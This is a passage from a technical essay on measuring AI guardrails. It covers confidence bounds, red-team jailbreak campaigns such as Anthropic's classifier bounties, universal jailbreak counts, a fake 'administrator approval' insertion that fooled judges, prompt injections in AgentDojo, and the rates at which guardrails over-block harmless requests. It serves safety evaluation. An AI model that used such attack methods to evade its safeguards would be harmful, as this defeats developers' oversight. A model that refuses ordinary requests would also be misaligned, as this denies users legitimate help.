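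In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was at least 4.25 × 10^-7, or about one in 2.4 million. The upper limit is more than 100,000 times the lower one, so the risk remains largely unknown. To give an exact upper limit, the search would also have to account for nearly all the harmless answers, and there are far too many to do that.

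In that test, an answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, and the model sampled only from its ten most likely tokens at each step. The bound is exact under that definition and those settings. To apply the method to an output guardrail, a tester would count only the harmful answers that the guardrail allows.

*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a framework for bounding the risk over many possible conversations. It links prompts with related meanings in a network, then draws conversations from the network in three ways. The simplest picks prompts independently, another follows links from one prompt to the next, and the most aggressive adapts its path to steer towards a harmful request. A separate language model judges the answers, and the Clopper-Pearson method gives lower and upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophic answer. *Lumos* (2025), a system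 for writing such specifications as programs, draws independent samples from the specified distribution for the same calculation.

Both of C3LLM's bounds therefore have a confidence level and apply to the chosen distribution of conversations. The lower bound for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, exceeded 70% on cybercrime under one distribution. Amazon's Nova Premier had consistently low risk, largely because its built-in guardrails often blocked the content.

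Unlike an upper bound, a lower bound can refute a safety claim. If a developer claims that a model practically never helps with cybercrime, a lower bound of 70% on how often it helps shows that the claim is false for the tested distribution of conversations, provided the judge's labels are right. The lower bound also holds for stronger attackers, because someone free to choose any conversation could draw from the same distribution and so succeed at least as often. An upper bound does not carry over in this way, because a better attacker may find conversations that the distribution almost never produces.

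Long conversations also make proofs of safety harder. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that multiplying the guarantees for each turn gives a bound that decays exponentially. If every turn is at least 99% likely to be safe, the guarantee falls to 82% for 20 turns and 37% for 100. The paper's framework is meant to tighten the bound by grouping parts of a conversation into modes and separately bounding the safety of staying in a mode and of moving between modes.

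### Rules that a gate can enforce without error

Proofs are much stronger when the rule concerns facts that software can check exactly. Ray asks which policies a gate that allows or blocks an AI agent's proposed actions can enforce with no violations and no interference with an agent that complies. His theorem gives two conditions, which are jointly necessary and sufficient:

- Every violation must happen at a definite point, so that a finite record of actions is enough to show it.
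- The gate's memory and the checks available to it must be enough to tell which records still comply.

The proof constructs the gate. It tracks the actions so far and refuses exactly those that would turn a compliant record into a violation.

A daily cap on payments to each recipient meets both conditions. With a cap of $100 and $90 already paid, the gate allows a payment of $10 and blocks one of $15. The guarantee covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those from an agent that an attacker controls, and the over-blocking rate is zero. The guarantee assumes that every payment passes through the gate and that the clock that determines when a new day starts is trustworthy. A recipient with two accounts could collect $200 a day if the policy applies the cap to each account instead of each person.

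The rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients has the same form, and the theorem would cover it if some component could always tell whether an email contains personal data. In practice, a fallible judge decides this. The gate provably stops every email the judge flags, but an email containing personal data can still get through if the judge misses it.

Attackers can influence a judge in ways that have no effect on a running total. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the text that the judges saw, without changing the underlying request or its correct label. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

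If the judge is fallible, the developer again has to calibrate a threshold, and the guardrail again blocks too many harmless requests. Ray repeatedly calibrated 23 judges on halves of a set with only 35 violations. At a 5% target miss rate, every judge blocked everything. This was unavoidable because conformal risk control needs at least 19 harmful examples for a 5% target, and each half had at most 18. At a 10% target, a judge based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

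Some policies fail Ray's conditions even when every fact can be checked exactly. One is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A missing confirmation might still arrive, so no finite record proves a violation. The gate has to decide before the payment goes through. Blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to comply, and allowing it risks a violation that nobody can reverse. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

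The theorem also takes the written policy as given, and a rule written so badly that it never blocks anything is trivial to enforce. Ray proves that for a sufficiently expressive rule language, no program can always determine whether a set of rules could ever block anything. A program can always determine this for a restricted language that includes spending caps and revoked access.

### What the NIST proof rules out

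In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. Vassilev says it shows that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". NIST describes the result as an extension of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

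Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, works from a later version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The argument runs as follows:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
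3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and output x.
4. That search program would be short. It contains n only once, and writing down a number as large as a million takes just 20 bits. For large n, the program is shorter than n bits and outputs x, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified.

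So the checker can never verify some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow, because the unverifiable truth concerns the length of the programs that can output x. A guardrail can block x without determining that length, and the paper defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks. The theorem also applies to a guardrail that blocks everything, which no prompt can evade. A guardrail that allows only 100 approved questions is also finite, and an attacker cannot get any other prompt past it.

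Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a large enough table could in principle list the right verdict for each one. In practice, he points out, there are not enough resources on Earth to go through them all.

His observations about language support a more modest version of the conclusion without relying on Gödel. A request to be shown how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. If the guardrail receives only the text, it must treat all three alike, so it will either allow the thief's request or wrongly block the other two. This is a reason to doubt that any useful guardrail for open-ended conversation can avoid both errors.

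Even if Vassilev's conclusion is correct, it establishes only that some prompt gets through, not how common such prompts are or how hard they are to find. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no recipe. The result would rule out the claim that a guardrail stops every possible attack on an open-ended system. A developer can still bound the miss rate on a stated distribution of attacks, limit the probability of a particular answer under every prompt, or enforce a payment cap exactly.

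NIST recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails against them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. Vassilev says the aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. A miss rate does not measure the resources needed, because an attacker who finds a single working prompt can reuse it and share it.

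## Red-team campaigns and attackers who adapt

A red team attacks a system with its owner's agreement, to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do. Its members can see which attempts the guardrail blocked, change the next one and keep whatever works. Real attackers can do the same, and some need only one success. A bound on the share of independent prompts that get through therefore does not bound the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through.

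### How retries change the odds

If a guardrail misses a share p of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a guardrail misses none of 520 prompts, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.57%. If the true rate is that high, an attacker has a 44% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 520.

Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. If the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, sending one prompt 100 times is no better than sending it once. Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose one attacker in 100 has a method that works 57% of the time and the other 99 have nothing that works. The average success rate is still 0.57% per attempt, but only about 1% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts, instead of the 44% that would succeed if every attempt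 had the same independent chance.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker learns from each blocked attempt, so that the next one is 1.02 times as likely to succeed. The chance of success then rises from 0.57% on the first attempt to about 4% on the hundredth, and the chance of at least one success is more than 80%. A fixed test set cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only the average success of attempts that nobody adjusted after a block.

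Every system can fail even when few attacks succeed, as a 2025 competition showed. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in about a month, averaging about 900 each. More than 62,000 attacks, or about 3.4%, succeeded, and every agent broke its own rules at least once. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

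### Anthropic's first campaign

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large red-team campaign by Anthropic. The researchers protected a model with two classifiers that screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checked prompts, and the other checked answers as the model wrote them.

The red team tried to find a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define this as a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that a non-expert would need correct answers to many questions to build a weapon, so a method that works on nearly all of them is far more dangerous than a single leaked answer.

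Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten set questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if a grading model found at least half as much of the key information in it as in a typical answer from an unguarded model. Anthropic estimates that 183 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. It estimates from usage logs and participants' own reports that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

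None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine answered more than six. When the graders required full detail, no report answered more than five. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the threshold. If answering seven questions at half the detail had counted as success, nine reports would have succeeded. However, the researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied, because participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers.

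One way to bound the result is to treat each active participant as an independent trial. Since none of the 183 participants succeeded completely, the upper bound on the chance that a similar person would do so in similar conditions is 1.6%. Participants averaged about 26 hours each, so the bound does not cover someone who works for six months. It also allows up to about 16 successes among 1,000 people like the participants, and anyone who succeeded could publish the method.

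The system they attacked was also unfit for use, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers with much lower refusal rates and tested them on a random tenth of the prompts from the campaign. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the original system. But the researchers acknowledge that the results may not be fully representative, because participants had written those prompts in response to the original system's verdicts and not the improved system's. The campaign's 4,720 hours are evidence about the original system at its original operating point.

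### Anthropic's second campaign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a campaign against a system with a refusal rate low enough for everyday use. In this system, a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 queries. They were again trying to find one attack that worked across a set of questions, this time eight.

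The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants found one after 30 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight at that level of detail.

Cunningham and colleagues report this as 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate of the four systems they compared. The figure rests on a single event. Multiplying the rate by the number of queries recovers the count, and the exact method then gives a two-sided 95% interval:

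| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe followed by classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The upper end of the newest system's interval is more than 200 times the lower end, and the interval includes the previous generation's rate. If the two systems were equally easy to break per query, the newest would have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. These counts do not establish that the newest system is stronger, although it may well be.

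The rate also depends on which queries are included. Cunningham and colleagues included only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to leave out people who were using the programme's access for other purposes. This filter is sensible, but it keeps every harmless query from the remaining users, and a different cut-off would give a different rate.

The campaigns also differed in their terms. For the two newest systems, Anthropic stopped charging queries against participants' credits, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions. Participants may send more queries per idea when queries don't use up credits, which would lower the success rate per query without making the guardrail harder to beat. Measuring successes per hour avoids that problem, but with one success in 1,736 hours, the confidence interval runs from one per 312 hours to one per 69,000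 hours.

These intervals also treat each query or hour as a separate trial, although a red-teamer's thousandth query builds on the previous 999. They apply only to attackers like the participants. In the campaign against the system with two classifiers in sequence, nobody found an attack that made the system answer all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

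### Counting a campaign as one trial

For adaptive attacks, Kaur proposes counting the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

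The weight of a failed campaign depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no system failures to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe system fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000.

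Other teams' failures can be much weaker evidence. The first two rows below use Kaur's illustrative rates, and the third shows a hypothetical weak team.

| Chance of breaking an unsafe system | Chance of breaking an acceptable system | Odds favouring "acceptable" after one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 15% | 10% | 1.06 to 1 |

The team in the second row breaks nearly every system, acceptable or not, so its rare failures are mostly luck. Even five failed campaigns by such teams favour "acceptable" by only 7.6 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single failure by the first team. The third team breaks almost no systems, so its failures are also weak evidence. The first two teams both have high success rates against unsafe systems, so that rate alone does not determine how strong the evidence from a failed campaign is.

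To estimate q₁, evaluators need a reference system that they know to be vulnerable. If the same team breaks the reference but not the target, that is some evidence that the target is harder to break. Without the reference, evaluators can't tell whether the team failed because it lacked skill, time or suitable tools. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such references but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

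One successful run against the reference does not establish a rate of 90%. Even if the team breaks it in nine campaigns out of ten, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. With q₀ at 10%, one failed campaign against the target then favours "acceptable" by as little as 2.3 to 1. The reference must also have weaknesses like those the team is looking for in the target, since a system with an obvious flaw is easy to break.

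Estimating q₀ is even harder, because it requires a system that people already agree is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which understates the evidence. Anthropic's campaigns do not provide either probability. The 13 vulnerabilities in the previous-generation system show that the participants could find such flaws, but not how often a single campaign would find one.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a comparison of four models by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

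The results on the first two models show that the search can find universal jailbreaks where they are common. Because the random attacks are draws from a defined collection, finding no successes in 1,000 on the other two models also gives an ordinary upper bound of 0.3% on the share of such attacks that would be universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also reports that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while the unsuccessful searches put the cost above $14,200 for each of the other two.

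That cost applies to FAR.AI's search, which used publicly documented techniques. Another attacker may have a cheaper method. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### The UK AI Security Institute's five principles

The AI Security Institute is a UK government body that tests advanced AI systems, often in partnership with their developers. Its principles for evaluating safeguards, which include guardrails and a model's own refusals, form a sequence of steps. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers:

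1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.
2. List the safeguards they plan to use. Some stop people with access from misusing the system, some keep dangerous users out, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as red-team results, fixed tests and automated attacks. Outside parties should gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
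4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

The first step determines what a failed campaign is evidence about. A requirement to stop amateurs calls for different red-teamers from a requirement to stop a government's specialists. The fourth step makes the result provisional. Companies can automate part of this step. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Nancy Wang of the software company 1Password recommends running predefined attacks automatically whenever a model or prompt changes. Such tests can show when a guardrail has become worse at stopping known attacks, but they cannot replace a red team because they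 don't adapt.

### From attacker effort to estimated risk

Knowing that a guardrail took 30 hours to break does not show whether it is good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at the Institute, proposes a way to estimate risk from the effort needed to break a guardrail. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm, T.

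The developer starts with a set of requests that represent the steps toward some large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person has completed after each hour of work. If the real system would ban an attacker's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one instead of stopping the red-teamer. The developer then uses these records to estimate how much time evading the safeguards adds to completing any given number of requests.

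The next stage is called the uplift model. It estimates the expected yearly harm as

R = a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success. The average is over the different amounts of time that attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

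Suppose 100 people a year attempt the harm, of whom 80 give up after four weeks and 20 after twelve. For every week of useful requests, an attacker must spend another two weeks evading the safeguards. Twelve weeks with the guarded assistant therefore achieve only as much as four weeks with an unguarded one, and four weeks only as much as nine or ten days. Under the model's assumption that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work, the 80 who give up after four weeks all fail.

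| Situation | Chance of success, 4 weeks | Chance of success, 12 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 5% | 1.80 |
| Guarded assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.20 |

The unguarded assistant adds 1.76 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.16. If each success causes $100 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the added risk from $176 million to $16 million a year. The developer would then compare the $16 million with T.

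The weakest inputs are the number of attempts, the damage and the chances of success, which experts have to estimate and red-teaming cannot check. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose conservative versions of all of them. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which stops being true when someone publishes a universal jailbreak that every attacker can use.

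In the invented example, such a jailbreak would remove the evasion time and raise expected successes back to 1.80 a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching after release, including on black markets, and require the developer to respond within a month if the estimate is heading above T. The developer can improve the guardrail or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In their example simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

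That margin disappears if an attacker can cause the harm within days or with a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. The argument also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It requires red-teamers who are more capable on average than those novices and have at least the same resources. A safety case of this kind could succeed even if experts can break the guardrail.

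### What the Institute has found so far

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute's red-teamers have found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they have tested. The report does not state how many systems that was. The Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by then, but that total covers all of its research. Any wider claim depends on the number of systems whose safeguards were tested. If it were ten, the exact 95% lower bound on the share of similar systems that the Institute could break would be 74%.

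A May 2026 New York Times article, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reports that the Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that its red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI disclosed that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched.

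Some systems now take more effort to jailbreak. The Institute tested two models released six months apart, looking for universal jailbreaks that would get them to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. This is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it is based on one search per model, and another expert might have taken much more or less time.

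The improvement is also uneven. For one model, the Institute needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from the 2025 agent competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

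Expert hours are an uncertain guide to the effort a novice would need. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but a novice who obtains a finished attack can skip that work. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a draft scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how easy it is to discover and, separately, on how easy it is to deploy. The scheme also scores how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker and how many kinds of cyberattack it covers. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on the scheme until it is finished.

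## Over-blocking in tests and in live traffic

Attack tests contain no harmless inputs, so they cannot be used to measure how often a guardrail refuses them. The guardrail in Anthropic's first red-team campaign refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Measuring over-blocking requires a separate sample of harmless inputs, with its own upper bound.

### Why harmless inputs need their own sample

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) tested a gate between an AI agent and its tools. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action, such as uploading a particular file. Just before the agent acts, the gate checks the action against the pass and should block it if, for example, the recipient or the content has changed since the approval.

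Wang ran 1,360 inputs that the gate should stop and 100 that it should allow, and the gate made no mistakes on either group. The 95% Wilson intervals have upper limits of 0.282% for wrongly allowed actions and 3.699% for wrongly blocked ones. The second limit is 13 times as high only because the harmless sample was smaller, so testing more forbidden actions would not lower it. If an operator's agents take 10,000 legitimate actions a day, the result is compatible with up to about 370 wrong blocks a day.

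The harmless inputs were also less varied than their number suggests. Wang wrote 73 scenarios, only 5 of which the gate should allow. He adapted each one to four settings (payments, email, software deployment and file storage) and ran every version five times with new identifiers. As with BioFirewall's three templates, the upper bound depends on what counts as one trial. These are exact one-sided 95% bounds:

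| Trial unit | Forbidden actions | Bound on miss rate | Harmless actions | Bound on over-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input | 1,360 | 0.22% | 100 | 2.95% |
| Each scenario in each setting | 272 | 1.1% | 20 | 13.9% |
| Each scenario | 68 | 4.3% | 5 | 45.1% |

Wang calls his intervals descriptive and says they do not bound a deployment error rate. To bound one, he would need a sample of the legitimate actions that agents propose in deployment.

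The gate can allow an action, deny it or send it for review, and Wang counted both denial and review as "not allowed". For harmless actions, counting only denials would make the gate look more permissive than it is, since a user whose action goes to review still has to wait.

### When a low over-blocking rate is no achievement

Wang ran the same inputs through six other methods. The weakest checked only whether the agent had permission for that kind of operation on that resource, and it allowed 1,300 of the 1,360 forbidden actions, a miss rate of 96%. None of the seven methods blocked any of the 100 harmless actions, so the over-blocking rate alone could not distinguish the best method from the worst.

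Commercial guardrails can have the same problem outside the subjects they were built for. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity. They took the rules from over 150 policy documents and used language models to write texts that break each rule. The following table shows the share of harmful texts that five of the guardrails caught:

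| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's TextMod API | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Google's ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| AllenAI's WildGuard | 77.1% | 63.8% | 86.2% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) | 86.0% | 74.3% | 90.0% |

A guardrail that catches none of the harmful financial texts may be allowing everything about finance. A bank that tried the first three guardrails on its customers' harmless questions might see no wrong blocks for that reason and mistakenly conclude that they were precise.

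Checking only the catch rate can hide over-blocking. Meta's LlamaGuard 2 caught 86.6% of the harmful legal texts, more than any other guardrail in the study, but its F1 score on the legal texts was only 62.2. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of blocked texts that were harmful. Since half the texts in the benchmark are harmless, a guardrail that blocked everything would score 66.7. LlamaGuard 2 therefore probably blocked most of the harmless legal texts too.

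### Difficult harmless prompts and ordinary traffic

The harmless texts in POLY-GUARD are deliberately difficult. Kang and colleagues had a language model make each one by changing a harmful text as little as possible, keeping the sensitive subject but making the purpose safe. The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench test for excessive refusals with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

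An over-blocking rate on such prompts describes how the guardrail handles borderline cases. If it blocks 10% of them, it may rely too much on alarming words, and people who work with sensitive subjects, such as nurses or security engineers, may often be wrongly blocked. But the 10% doesn't predict how often an ordinary user will be wrongly blocked, because most ordinary requests aren't borderline. To predict that, the tester needs a random sample of real traffic, though it may contain too few borderline requests to show how the guardrail handles them.

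Developers can set a separate limit for each kind of input. When Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for Anthropic's improved classifiers in 2025, they allowed refusals to rise by up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, but by only 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

Even two samples of real conversations can give different refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection. On Anthropic's own traffic, one system refused 0.073% of queries, nearly twice the other's 0.038%.

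### Anthropic's refusal rates

Anthropic has published several refusal rates for these classifiers, and they are shares of different things:

| System | Refusal rate | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype in the first red-team campaign (2025) | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (2025) | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
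| Improved classifiers for chemical weapons only (2025) | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Probe followed by classifier (2026) | 0.05% | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |

The 0.38-point rise corresponds to 19 of the 5,000 conversations that Sharma and colleagues drew at random from free and paying users. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, the exact 95% upper bound on the rise is 0.56 points. The researchers found a more noticeable rise on questions about chemistry. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry and all the extra refusals fell there, a 0.38-point rise overall would mean a 38-point rise for people asking about chemistry.

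Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05%, a share of queries, with the earlier 0.38%, a share of conversations, which can contain many queries. The almost eightfold drop may therefore overstate the improvement. If conversations averaged eight queries and none had more than one refusal, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect 0.4% of conversations. The earlier figure also comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons.

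The paper's own table allows a closer comparison with the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The newest system refuses about a third less. The two systems developed in between refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The newest system's main advantage over those two is that it needs less computing power, about an eighth of what the more efficient one uses.

In the newest system, the probe flags about 5.5% of traffic and sends it to the larger classifier, but the system refuses only 0.05% of all traffic. An evaluator who counted every probe flag as a block would overstate the refusal rate about 110-fold.

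Chance variation in such a refusal rate is a minor concern for a company with heavy traffic, since 500 refusals in a million queries give an exact 95% upper bound of 0.054%. The bigger question is how many of the refusals were mistakes.

### What a block rate on unlabelled traffic can bound

The 0.05% is a block rate, the share of all queries that the guardrail blocks. Nobody has to label the queries to calculate it, but it mixes correct blocks with over-blocks. If h is the share of queries that are harmful, then

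block rate = h × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − h) × over-blocking rate

The same block rate can therefore come from very different guardrails. If 0.05% of queries are harmful, a guardrail with a 0.05% block rate could be blocking exactly those queries, or it could be missing all of them and blocking only harmless ones.

The block rate still sets a ceiling on over-blocking, because there cannot be more wrong blocks than blocks:

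over-blocking rate ≤ block rate ÷ (1 − h)

If at most 1% of queries are harmful and the guardrail blocks 0.05% of all queries, the over-blocking rate is at most 0.0505%. When traffic is mostly harmless, a guardrail's block rate is therefore close to its highest possible over-blocking rate during the measured period.

The block rate in live traffic can also reveal missed attacks, given an independent estimate of how common attacks are. If 0.1% of queries are harmful and a guardrail blocks only 0.05% of all queries, it must miss at least half of the harmful ones.

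An operator can estimate the over-blocking rate by labelling a random sample of the blocked queries. If about 0.05% of all queries are blocked and 160 of 200 sampled blocks are harmless queries, about 80% of blocks are wrong and the over-blocking rate is about 0.04%. This takes far less labelling than a random sample of all traffic, in which 2,000 queries would contain about one block.

### Why most blocks can be wrong when both error rates are low

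Suppose a guardrail receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It has a miss rate of 5% and an over-blocking rate of 0.05%.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |

The guardrail catches 95% of attacks and allows 99.95% of harmless requests, but about 84% of its blocks are wrong because harmless requests are 10,000 times as common as attacks. For every attack, it wrongly blocks about five harmless requests. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, more than 99.9% of its blocks would be correct.

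Whether 500 wrong blocks are too many depends on what happens after a block. If a wrongly blocked user has to rephrase a question, preventing 95 serious attacks may easily be worth it. If the operator bans every blocked account, it would ban about five innocent users for every attacker, assuming each block involves a different person.

For half the blocks to be correct, the over-blocking rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 31,500 independent harmless requests with no blocks, and showing that it is at most 0.05% would take 5,990. The 250 harmless prompts in XSTest are far too few for either. If the over-blocking rate were at the 3.699% upper bound from Wang's test, a million requests like these would include about 37,000 wrong blocks.

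Live traffic provides much less evidence about misses. The five missed attacks are among more than 999,000 allowed requests, so a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests has only about a 5% chance of containing at least one. The operator can learn about over-blocking from live traffic but still needs a collection of attacks to measure the miss rate.

### Blocks that change what an agent does next

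Blocking an agent's action may interrupt a longer task, and the agent may try something else. Ray first measured guardrails the usual way, on fixed lists of items. One of them, Meta's content-safety classifier Llama Guard 3, flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless calls in a set of 60 labelled tool calls.

Ray then gave Llama Guard 3 instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions, known as injections, in the material the agents read. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the 35 injections and 10% of the 97 legitimate tasks. The exact 95% upper bounds are about 61% for the miss rate and 17% for the over-blocking rate. Ray attributes the weaker result to a mismatch between the harmful content that Llama Guard learned to detect and the policies that agents must follow.

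These figures describe single verdicts. Ray argues that they cannot determine how a guardrail will perform once its blocks affect what the agent does next. Two agents might each propose a forbidden payment and have identical records when no guardrail is present. When a guardrail blocks the payment, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation, which the guardrail must also catch. Neither the unguarded records nor the guardrail's scores distinguish the two agents. Ray proves that no method limited to those data can always determine how much blocking is needed for safety.

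He also works through an artificial model in which an agent may try again once after a block. In 100 tasks, the first proposals are as follows:

- 40 get a high risk score, and 32 of these are violations.
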